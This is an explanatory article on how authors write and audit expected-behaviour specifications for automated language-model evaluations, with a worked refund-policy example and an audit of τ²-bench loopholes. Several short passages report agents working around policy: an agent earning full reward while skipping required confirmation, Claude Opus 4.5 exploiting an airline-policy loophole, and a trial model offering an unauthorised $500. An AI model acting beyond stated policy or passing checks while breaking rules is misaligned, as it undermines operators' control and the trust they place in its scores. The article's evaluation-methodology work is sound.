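# Author-written specifications of expected behaviour in automated evaluation of language models: how valid they are and how to check them

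## What a written expected behaviour does in an automated evaluation

In an automated evaluation of a language model, developers send the model a set of prompts, collect its responses, and have a program or a second language model decide which responses pass. Companies run these tests before they release a product or switch models. Researchers publish them as benchmarks, shared test sets that anyone can use to compare models.

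For each test case, someone has to write down what a correct response looks like. This written statement, in whatever form, is the expected-behaviour specification, or specification for short. The judge, a program or language model, compares a response with the specification and returns a verdict, which is a pass, a fail or a score. Often the people who build the test write the specifications themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 43.3% of them included newly handcrafted test items, the most common source. If a specification is wrong, a judge that follows it faithfully will return wrong verdicts.

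### From prompt to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can call software tools as well as talk. In one retail case, another language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both sums. The agent under test receives the shop's policy, the tools and her messages. The specification, which the agent does not see, consists of one permitted change to the shop's database (the return of the water bottle) and two figures that the agent has to mention, 54.04 and 41.64.

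When the conversation ends, a short program acts as judge. It compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the verdict is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

One miss therefore fails the case. The benchmark score is the average over all cases, so with 115 retail cases this one can change the score by almost 0.9 of a percentage point. The average doesn't show why a case failed. An agent can also pass despite breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that it could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm and still earn full reward.

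In the scheme that Bean and colleagues use, a benchmark's authors start from a phenomenon, pick a task to represent it, score the task with a metric and then make a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A wrong stored answer therefore slightly distorts the claim about reasoning.

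### A refund policy with 200 cases

An invented example makes the parts easier to inspect. A shop wants to test its customer-service assistant and has a written refund policy:

1. An unopened item gets a full refund if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery of the order.
2. An opened item in working condition gets store credit within the same 30 days.
3. A faulty item gets a full refund within 90 days of delivery, opened or not.
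4. In all other cases the assistant refuses. Refunds above $500 go to a human employee.

One employee writes 200 test cases, each with a customer's message, an order record and one expected action: refund, store credit, refusal or handover. Each verdict counts for half a percentage point of the final score.

In the easiest kind of case, a customer wants to return an unopened, working toaster 45 days after delivery. The employee could write the specification in any of these forms.

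| Form | What the author writes for the toaster |
|---|---|
| Reference answer (one model answer for comparison) | "I'm sorry, the 30-day return period has ended, so I can't refund the toaster." |
| Rubric (a list of criteria, usually with points) | +5 explains that the period has ended; −10 promises a refund |
| Refuse-or-answer label | "refuse" |
| Gold action (the single action or end state that passes) | The assistant closes the request as "refused: out of time" |
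| Program test | A script that fails the response if the order has a new refund entry |
| Prose description | "The assistant declines, even if the customer claims that an employee promised a refund." |

Published evaluations use all six. Stored answers are the most common basis for grading. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used a language-model judge. Rubrics suit open-ended responses better. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each rubric item pairs a criterion with positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Each call to the judge contains the conversation and a single criterion, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which reprints the grading prompt. The judge therefore receives a doctor's reasons for writing a criterion only if the criterion's text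 includes them.

A reference answer includes incidental wording and choices, so the judge has to guess which details matter, whereas a rubric can leave the incidental ones out. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, drew its criteria from the replies physicians had actually given, and physicians revised them until they had no more changes. During this process, criteria that fitted only the original reply were removed or rewritten.

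The shortest form of written expected behaviour is a label for whether the model should refuse or answer. For one set of questions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), the judge classifies every response as either "refusal" or "hallucination". SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, uses program tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes. Expected behaviour can also be written in prose, as in a case from a successor to τ-bench that appears in EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation. The case's stated purpose is to check that the agent refuses a forbidden cancellation, even when the customer mentions having been told that she didn't need insurance.

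A single case can also combine several forms. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund request, the database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, the agent must make a refund call of at most $100 after an identity check, the conversation must take no more than ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. The author decides on each requirement separately and can get any of them wrong.

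### One wrong answer, and one case with two right ones

In one of the 200 refund cases, a customer has used a kettle for 24 days, it no longer heats, and she wants her money back. The author had clause 2 in mind and wrote "store credit" as the expected behaviour, but clause 3 plainly requires a full refund. An assistant that pays the refund meets the standard the evaluation is meant to measure, but the judge fails it because its response doesn't match the expected behaviour.

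In another case, an order arrived in two parcels, one 34 days ago and one 12 days ago, and the customer wants to return an unopened lamp from the first. Clause 1 counts the 30 days from "delivery of the order". The lamp qualifies for a refund if delivery means the arrival of the last parcel, but not if each parcel starts its own 30 days. The author wrote "refuse", but a sensible employee could defend either action. The case is underdetermined, meaning that the visible rules and facts support more than one behaviour.

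*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) makes the same distinction in an audit of τ²-bench, another successor of τ-bench. It calls a case an annotation conflict when no reading of the policy permits the gold action, and a loophole when the gold action follows from one of several valid readings. The kettle case is an annotation conflict and needs a new answer, while the lamp case is a loophole and needs either a clearer policy clause or a specification that accepts both actions.

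A loophole of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores on τ²-bench. The benchmark's airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin, and it doesn't specify whether a passenger who has moved up a cabin may then change the flight. Anthropic reports that the model "failed" a flight-booking case by finding a loophole in the policy, although the customer got a better solution. Anthropic's system card for the model, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes this cabin-change route and attributes the lower scores to a grading rubric that expected outright refusal. The model stopped using the route when Anthropic added wording to say that the policy was intended to block every way of changing the flight. This is fairly good evidence that the problem was the policy's wording, not the model's ability to follow it.

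### Specification error and judge error

A specification error occurs when applying the specification perfectly produces the wrong verdict, while a judge error occurs when the judge misapplies the specification. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited two tax benchmarks that provide a clear example of each.

On the form in RuleArena Tax, the taxpayer must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction is 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the entry should be 0. The program that produced the reference answers lacked the zero rule and carried −1,090 forward, which gave a refund of $387 instead of $703 owed. A model that answers $703 therefore fails, even though the judge compares the two numbers correctly. When Xiao and Cai restored the rule, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed.

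In the SARA tax task of LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, the stored answer to one case was $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13. The specification was fine, and the scorer accepts answers within about ten per cent of the stored one. But the scorer deleted the decimal point before parsing the number, so it read the answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it.

Distinguishing the two errors is useful in practice because a better judge would have corrected the verdict on the SARA answer but not the one on the RuleArena answer. In the refund set, the kettle case is a specification error. It would be a judge error if the author had correctly written "refund" and the judge had failed the reply "I've sent the $40 back to your card" because the word "refund" was missing. In the lamp case, an assistant that refuses correctly passes, but one that gives a refund wrongly fails because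 of the specification.

Specification errors and scoring errors can be hard to tell apart when the test is a program, because the same code is both the specification and the judge. Xiao and Cai describe a scheduling task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, that allows at most one hour between requests, while the checking code allows 24 hours. They treat this as a scoring fault, but by the definition above it is a specification error, because the code is the only statement of what passes and it runs as written.

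Vague rubrics raise a similar difficulty. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write the evaluator as M(p, x) = J(p, x; r), where J is the judge model, r the rubric, p the prompt and x the response. Changing r therefore changes the evaluator, even if J stays the same. In their example, a judge given a rubric for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply may give a high score to a fluent message that invents a 60-day return window when the policy has 30. One could blame the judge for missing the falsehood or the rubric's author for omitting the 30-day limit, and Roy and colleagues choose to edit the rubric.

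### Reliability, validity and kappa

A judge is reliable if repeated gradings of the same responses agree, and valid if its verdicts measure what the evaluation claims to measure. If the judge graded the kettle example a hundred times, it would fail it every time, which would make it perfectly reliable but not valid. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people tend to infer validity from reliability, and that reliability is much easier to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of their benchmark's validity.

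The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two reviewers each grade the same 100 responses from the refund assistant. Each passes 90, and they agree on 84, only slightly more than they would by chance. Two people who each passed 90% of responses at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The reviewers both passed 82 responses, both failed 2, and split on the other 16, so they shared only two of the ten failures each of them found.

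Kappa can be far higher with almost the same raw agreement. In one of the human checks in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, people and the judge agreed on 83.3% of examples, and kappa was 0.75. These figures imply a chance agreement of about one third, as expected with three equally common labels. When most responses pass, an agreement percentage is close to uninterpretable without the chance level, or at least the underlying counts.

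### Why it matters who wrote the specification

Kappa can be high even when the specification is wrong, because a human and a judge who both follow a wrong answer will agree. In that same check, the human annotators worked from the stored gold answer, and in another they used the same rubric as the judge. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between people and a judge that took the grading notes as ground truth. Such figures are good evidence that a judge applies its instructions as a person would, but they are not evidence that the instructions are right.

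The person who writes an evaluation typically decides what it is about and which answer is correct, and often checks the result. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, four of the five people who validated the judge were also authors. Agreement in pairs that included the outsider was at least as high as in pairs of authors, which is reassuring, though one outsider is a weak safeguard.

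Even carefully checked specifications can contain errors. Yao and colleagues wrote the policies, customer instructions and expected database changes of τ-bench. They ran an agent on each draft instruction and revised it in light of what the agent did, until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They also ran every retail case more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. This procedure finds cases where the agent and the author diverge, provided the author recognises the agent's reading as legitimate. It is much less effective at finding mistakes that both make. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page now lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline cases, and some of the cases excluded from Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* have answer keys that include flight cancellations the policy forbids. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected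 expected actions and ambiguities, and it credits many of the revisions to outside audits in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement.

Authors do have one advantage, which is that they know what the test is for. The employee who wrote the refund cases may even have written the policy, and could decide the right answer for the lamp, as long as that decision is also added to the policy that the assistant receives. The kettle is harder. Someone may notice a slip in one case because it clashes with a similar case, but a mistaken belief about the policy creates no such clash, because the author applies it everywhere. If the employee thinks that opened items only ever get store credit, and 12 of the 200 cases involve an opened item with a fault, all 12 will have the same wrong answer. An assistant that follows the policy will lose six percentage points. A colleague who grades its responses against the answer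 sheet will fail the same 12, and will notice the mistake only by rereading clause 3.

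## Writing the expected behaviour

The employee who writes the refund cases works from a policy, so a colleague can trace the wrong answer for the kettle to a clause. Many authors have no such document, so they must first decide what to base the correct behaviour on. They can then decide what form to write it in, whether to read model responses before writing it, and who else should write it.

### Where the target comes from

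A specification is easiest to defend when it comes from a written policy. Anyone who doubts the specification can look up the clause it is based on, and can see when that clause doesn't settle the case, as with the lamp. But policies are written to guide how people or models act, so their sentences don't always work as tests.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the behaviour rules that AI developers publish. The study took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to generate prompts for each one. The final set had 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and 16 models answered them. The judge received the statement as its rubric, with examples of good and bad responses, and returned a yes or a no. The main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of responses that pass when a developer's model answers prompts about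 that developer's rules and then judges its own answers. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

An auditor who uses a developer's own rules has the advantage of not having to defend a separate standard. Using the same model to answer and to judge is riskier, because it may misread a rule the same way both times. Ahmed and colleagues got similar scores when they averaged over judges from three developers, so this probably didn't distort the results much.

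The wording of the rules caused more trouble. Under one OpenAI statement, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also avoid being prescriptive, disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges failed models that responded to an emergency with CPR instructions. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the narrow wording and the judges' literal reading of it. An author who uses such a statement has to add what it requires in the particular case, which makes the specification partly the author's own work.

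Where no policy exists, a domain expert can supply the expected answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract tests built from decisions that human reviewers had made in their ordinary work. For each contract clause, the reviewers recorded whether it broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. The decisions were sound, but a bug in the import script stored a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the metadata, even if the reviewer had described the clause as a violation in a comment. An automated optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the prompt under test because this improved agreement with the wrong label. Keeping the expert's reason next to the label at least makes such contradictions easy to find.

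When neither a policy nor a profession defines the expected behaviour, the researcher has to describe it from scratch. This gives the researcher the most freedom but the least protection against mistakes. In one of Wahi's contract suites, each of the 47 cases had its own written assertion. One assertion required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, an answer it could not reach through any honest reading of the contract.

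A model can write specifications far faster than any of these people, but using one can change what a score means, as Wahi's code-quality benchmark shows. Senior engineers scored 15 of the benchmark's 54 directories of code on four qualities and overall, and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39 directories.

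A separate judge prompt that Wahi tuned on a 15-directory subset matched the human scores exactly 80% of the time on that subset, but only 51.9% of the time over all 54 directories. If the subset consists of the 15 human-scored directories, as the description suggests, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. Poor labels on the 39 could also explain part of it, and we can't separate the two explanations using these figures because no engineer scored the directories outside the tuning set.

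Model-written rubrics also differ from expert ones in content. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares the two on medical and research questions and finds that models capture some of the general intent but miss the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests the overlap more directly by changing a response to meet or fail a single criterion, then scoring it on another rubric. Changes that made a response meet a model-written criterion it had failed were irrelevant to the expert's rubric in 82 to 87% of cases. The expert may be wrong in some of these cases, but a model trained or selected on the generated rubric would often improve at something the expert hadn't asked for.

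A common compromise is to have a model draft the expected behaviour and an expert finish it. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the task's contributor or another expert works from a model's draft. At least one more expert in the field then reviews the result, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

### One answer, several answers or weighted criteria

A single reference answer is enough when the question has one correct result. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used six model configurations as judges to grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For twelve of the questions, Lin removed the detailed marking criteria but kept the official answer. The judges remained just as consistent with one another. Their intraclass correlation (the share of score variation due to the answers rather than the judges) was 0.888, compared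 with 0.880 under the full marking scheme. When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

For exam questions like these, an author who already has a good answer may gain little by writing criteria around it. But the experiment had no human graders, so it mostly measures whether judges agree. The result also may not hold for other kinds of questions, because an exam board picks questions that its official answer can settle.

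Other tasks allow solutions that the author didn't think of. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report from SWE-bench Verified about a crash when a user enters an out-of-range year. The official fix returns the text "0-0-0", and the tests require exactly that, although the bug report never mentions it. Thirteen of fifteen submitted fixes used the software's existing fallback for other malformed dates. None of the fifteen passed the tests, but nine got full marks on a rubric that listed what the bug report required.

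If there are only a few acceptable responses, the author can list them. In the lamp example, the list needs only two entries, refund and refusal, as long as the policy stays ambiguous. A list keeps the judge's work simple, but the judge will fail any acceptable response that the author forgot. Lists also don't work for a medical consultation or an essay, where there are too many acceptable responses to list.

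Those need criteria, and the author then has to decide how to combine them into a score. Gerek and colleagues give each criterion a weight w of 1, 2 or 3, and a judge marks it as met (s = 1) or unmet (s = 0). The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This formula lets a response make up for a serious failure with minor successes. Suppose a refund rubric gives 3 points for the correct action, 2 for stating the deadline and 1 for politeness. An assistant that pays a refund it should have refused gets half marks if it is polite and states the right deadline. In the coding study, one fix scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the package from loading. A response that misses a requirement every acceptable response must meet should therefore fail, whatever else it gets right. τ-bench does this by multiplying its two checks. Weights should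 cover only the remaining requirements.

Criteria can also be too specific. Gerek and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing model to include only what any correct solution would satisfy, yet the official fixes averaged 0.814 on their own rubrics, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. Some of these fixes may fall short, and the judge may have misread others, but part of the loss probably comes from criteria that the task never implied. Criteria can overlap too, and if one change to a response satisfies three of them, the author has unintentionally tripled the weight of that property. *Xpertbench* sensibly limits each criterion to a single, well-defined requirement, which should prevent some of this overlap.

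In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge agrees with people more often when it answers several small questions instead of one large one. They found that this depends on how the criteria are presented. They compared human scores with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on student essays and on responses to written instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

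| GPT-4o and human experts on instruction-following | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| One overall score from 1 to 5 | 0.536 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, one per call to the judge | 0.464 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, all in one call | 0.167 |

When all the criteria were in one call, the judge tended to answer "yes" to everything. Llama showed the same pattern. On the essays, using a separate call for each criterion also helped in most comparisons, and GPT-4o agreed with people more when the rubric included context and three scored examples (one high, one middling, one low). For word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.439 with all criteria in one call to 0.554 with separate calls, context and examples. Llama's results on that trait got worse when Huynh and colleagues added the context and examples to separate calls.

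Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The experiment is still a reason for authors to test a rubric on a sample that people have scored, in the exact format the judge will receive, before writing 200 rubrics. The method for combining points into a score needs the same test. Huynh and colleagues used the share of "yes" answers as the score, and they suspect this lowered agreement because it treats every criterion as equally important.

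### Before or after seeing responses

An author who writes the specification before any model has answered can't adjust it to suit a particular model. But people often find out what they want only by reading responses they dislike.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a judge. The user edits the criteria and marks some responses as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best fit those marks. Nine practitioners who had built language-model products each tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The task was to evaluate 100 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was instructed to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet and not to extract hashtags.

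Seven participants started from criteria and two chose to grade responses first. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad response, though the tool made them start a new round to do so. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. One noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to work out whether the ban on hashtags covered that, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others at first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

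Shankar and colleagues count both changes as drift, but they have very different consequences for a benchmark. The hashtag question was already present in the instructions, and the response only revealed it. With the proper nouns, the participants wanted to lower the standard to what the model could do, so a stronger model would have left them with a stricter test.

The study was small, used one simple task, and had no comparison group that wrote criteria without grading, so it can't show that the later criteria were better. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because new responses keep raising new questions. That is plausible, but the study was too short to test it.

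Later work has found similar shifts among people who grade responses. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators confused and merged the criteria they were given, and over two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that scientists' standards changed between two waves of rating research ideas, and corrects for the change using a control idea they rated in both waves.

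The largest of these comparisons is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which analyses votes on pairs of model answers. Seventeen of eighteen unchanged models received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the change over the same months in pairs of other unchanged models reduced the average to 0.19. An author who revises a specification over a long period can use this method by keeping a fixed set of old responses and grading them again alongside the new ones. The standard has become stricter if the old responses now get lower marks.

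Specifications for mathematics should be less vulnerable, because the correct answer doesn't depend on taste. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, each with a unique answer. A contributor entered a question and its answer, and five models then attempted the question. The contributor could go on to write a full solution only if at most three of the models matched the entered answer. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had already qualified.

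Writing out the solution exposed further mistakes. After the workshop, a language model reviewed all the submissions and flagged 16 possible problems, which led the authors to revise 12 questions and remove 3. During later test runs they corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The fourth new answer matched neither the author's original answer nor the model's, which is some evidence that the authors were checking the mathematics and not just deferring to the model.

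These corrections almost certainly made the benchmark more accurate, but errors were more likely to be corrected where a model and an author disagreed. The authors rechecked every question that no model had solved after three stages of testing, whereas a wrong reference answer that a model happened to match would have looked like a success. Such matches should be rare when the answer is a polynomial that can't be guessed, but they would be common in a refund set with four possible actions.

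Separately, the entry rule lowered the scores of five models, because Stump and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of those five had failed. GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the 100 questions in that first stage, and GPT-6 Astra solved 91 in September 2026. Part of that gap comes from the selection, and part from the web search and code execution that only the later models had.

A reasonable procedure is for the author to write a first version from the policy, then revise it after reading responses from a model that will not appear in the final comparison. The author has to justify each change without referring to the responses, for example with "clause 3 covers this" rather than "most models do it this way". The author records each change, applies it to all similar cases, and stops editing before running the models under comparison.

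### One author or several

Two competent authors can write different specifications for the same task, and a benchmark that uses only one of them hides the difference. Gerek and colleagues measured how large this difference can be by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics from scratch for each of 100 coding tasks, then scoring the same submitted fixes with each rubric.

| On a scale from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation of scores |
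|---|---|
| Same rubric, repeated judging | 0.0200 |
| Rubrics written independently for the same task | 0.0814 |

A fix's score changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another, which is a third of the gap between the average scores of fixes that pass the tests (0.84) and fixes that fail them (0.51). Within a task, rankings of four fixes agreed less between rubrics (Kendall's tau of about 0.74) than between repeated runs of the judge with the same rubric (0.960). Across many tasks, the choice of rubric mattered less on average. The probability that a passing fix outscored a failing one stayed between 0.818 and 0.842 for all three sets of rubrics.

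Many evaluations run the judge five times and report how closely the scores agree, but this would have missed most of this variation. Averaging over three rubrics would reduce the standard deviation from 0.081 to about 0.047 if their errors were independent, but it would not correct for a requirement that the model overlooks every time.

A single model wrote all three versions of these rubrics from a single set of instructions. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment with people, in which several experts independently write rubrics for the same cases. Their rubrics could easily vary more, because people differ in training, opinion and what they happen to remember. They might also vary less, if the experts share a professional standard.

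Huynh and colleagues used student essays for which people in two separate projects had written rubrics. One rubric awards marks for conventions such as spelling, while under the other, graders must ignore conventions. Only the second rubric mentions awareness of the audience. The correlation (tau) between human scores under the two rubrics was between 0.59 and 0.68. But different people graded under each rubric, and one rubric gave an overall score while the other scored separate traits, so it's impossible to say how much of the disagreement comes from the rubric writers' choices.

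A second author and a reviewer do different jobs. A reviewer who reads a finished rubric can object to its criteria but, as Gerek and colleagues point out, can't tell from them what the author left out. The same limit applies to voting. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts vote separately on whether to keep each candidate criterion and suggest changes to it. Criteria with at least two votes are kept, and overlapping ones are merged. Voting removes one person's eccentric demands, but it can also remove a correct point that only one of the three knew about.

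Having two people write every case independently doubles the most laborious part of the work. For the refund set, a second employee could write just 30 of the 200 cases, working from the policy alone. If all 30 match the first employee's versions, the remaining risk of error comes mostly from the policy and from beliefs that both employees share. Four or five mismatches would be a good reason to have the other 170 written twice too.

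### One refund case, written twice

A customer writes that her espresso machine has stopped heating and that she wants her money back. The order record shows an opened machine that cost $640 and arrived 47 days ago. A hurried author might write this reference answer:

"The assistant apologises, explains that faulty items are covered for 90 days and refunds the $640."

The author stopped reading after clause 3. Under clause 4, refunds above $500 go to a human employee, so a judge that follows this text will fail the correct response and pass one that makes an unauthorised payment. The text also leaves unclear whether a response without an apology should pass. Because it cites no clause, a colleague who checks it has to search the whole policy to find the mistake.

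A better version separates what decides the verdict from what doesn't:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Basis | Clause 3 (faulty, within 90 days) and the $500 limit in clause 4 |
| Pass | When the conversation ends, the request is with a human employee and the order shows no refund or store credit |
| Fail | The assistant issues a refund or credit of any amount, refuses the request, or closes it without a handover |
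| No effect on the verdict | An apology, the exact wording, questions about the fault before the handover |
| Judge | A program that reads the order record and the status of the request |

The author added the words "of any amount" after the first draft of this version, because a trial model that wasn't part of the comparison had offered the customer $500 on the spot to spare her the wait. The policy already ruled out this offer, since clause 3 promises a full refund and clause 4 leaves a refund of this size to an employee.

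A second employee, working from the policy alone, also chose the handover, but asked whether delivery charges count towards the $500. The answer makes no difference at $640, but for a $495 machine with $10 delivery, both a refund and a handover would be defensible. The owner of the policy would have to decide whether delivery counts before anyone could write that case with a single correct action.

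## Finding defects in a draft specification

The second employee noticed the question about delivery charges only while writing a case about an expensive machine. An author can search for such gaps systematically, ideally before any model has a score that somebody wants to defend. For the refund set, the search could go in this order:

1. Read the policy clause by clause, without the test cases, and write down every gap.
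2. Find the cases that each gap touches, and decide whether the policy forbids the expected action or merely allows other actions too. Check as well that each case shows the model every fact the expected action depends on.
3. Ask the policy's owner to close the gaps in the policy itself. If the owner can't, accept every defensible action.
4. If a case has a rubric, list what the task requires and compare that list with the criteria.
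5. Ask people who know the subject which criteria are essential, and compare their answers with the weights.
6. Write responses that fit the rubric's wording but shouldn't pass, score them, and revise any criterion that rewards them.

### Four questions for each clause

Most of the method for the first three steps comes from Cao's audit of τ²-bench. Cao asked four questions about every policy clause before looking at any model's results. Each question reveals a gap in the refund policy.

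| Test | Question | A gap in the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | Refunds above $500 go to an employee, but the policy doesn't mention store credit above $500 |
| Boundary | Does it settle the edge cases? | A customer asks 30 days and two hours after delivery |
| Composition | Do the clauses still give one answer when several apply? | A customer returns two unopened $300 blenders from one order, so each refund is below the limit but the total is above it |
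| Assumption | Does it rely on something unstated? | "Delivery of the order" assumes that an order arrives all at once, which is the problem with the lamp |

A catch-all like the one in clause 4 ("in all other cases the assistant refuses") closes most scope gaps, but not always with the answer the owner would want. For example, the assistant would refuse a customer who received the wrong toaster and reported it on day 31.

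Cao sorts the gaps into five kinds. One is a scope gap, a situation the policy doesn't mention. For example, the airline in τ²-bench forbids changes to a basic economy flight, but its policy doesn't cover cancelling the flight and booking another. A "silent-on-edge" clause covers the topic but omits a condition. One clause offers a certificate to customers who change or cancel a delayed booking, but doesn't specify what happens to those who keep the booking. An implicit precondition is a rule that depends on an undefined idea. Agents must transfer requests they can't handle, for example, and it's unclear whether these include requests that are possible but forbidden.

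Compositional ambiguity arises when each rule is clear but the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may apply them one after another, as with the cabin upgrade that makes a basic economy flight changeable. Finally, two clear clauses can conflict by requiring different actions in the same situation. The only conflict in the catalogue involves a gold action that Cao considers plainly wrong, so all 17 loopholes belong to the other four kinds.

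### A wrong answer or a debatable one

In airline Task 44, a customer asks to cancel insured flights for reasons other than health or weather, the only two reasons the insurance covers. The gold action cancels the flights anyway. Cao therefore calls this an annotation conflict, like the kettle case, and the gold action has to change.

Even this verdict can be disputed. In discussing another case, Cao observes that the policy's conditions for cancelling could be read as conditions for a refund only. On that reading, the cancellation in Task 44 might be allowed. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the gold action as what the company really wants and the policy as a flawed description of it. It keeps the answer for Task 44 and adds a sentence to the policy that extends the insurance to other legitimate, unforeseen circumstances. Changing either the answer or the policy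 makes the case consistent, but only someone who can speak for the company can decide which change is right, so an author who finds such a conflict should ask before correcting either text.

The certificate for delayed flights is a better example of a real loophole. The policy lets an agent offer it "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but doesn't make clear whether the change or cancellation is a condition or just what usually happens. The expected answer was originally to give a certificate to a customer who kept the booking, and τ³-bench later reversed this. If the people responsible for a benchmark can read a clause both ways, choosing either reading doesn't show that a model is unable to follow policies.

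To decide whether to attribute a failed run to a loophole, Cao asks whether the agent relied on a particular clause, whether that clause is ambiguous or doesn't cover the situation, and whether a competent human agent could defend the same decision. Cao excludes runs in which the simulated customer departed from its instructions or the agent made an unrelated mistake. Qualified reviewers may disagree about whether a competent human could defend the decision, because that is a matter of judgement.

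### What the loopholes did to scores

The audit covers 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Cao found all 17 loopholes by reading the policies, 15 in airline and two in retail. Five of the airline loopholes then showed up in failed runs, affecting seven tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven tasks and 51% of runs on the other airline tasks.

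| Successful airline runs | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Removing the seven tasks therefore raises GPT-5's overall rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the other two models gain less than a percentage point each. GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks. The variance of the four outcomes, which is 0 when all four agree and 0.25 when they split evenly, averaged 0.110 on those tasks and 0.068 on the rest.

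None of the twelve runs passed Task 27, in which a customer travelling with two others complains about a delay. The gold action was to issue a $150 certificate without changing the booking. In one run, GPT-5 treated a booking change as a condition of the certificate, so it changed the flights before issuing the $150 certificate. It had done everything the specification required, but the run scored zero because the new flights did not match the expected database.

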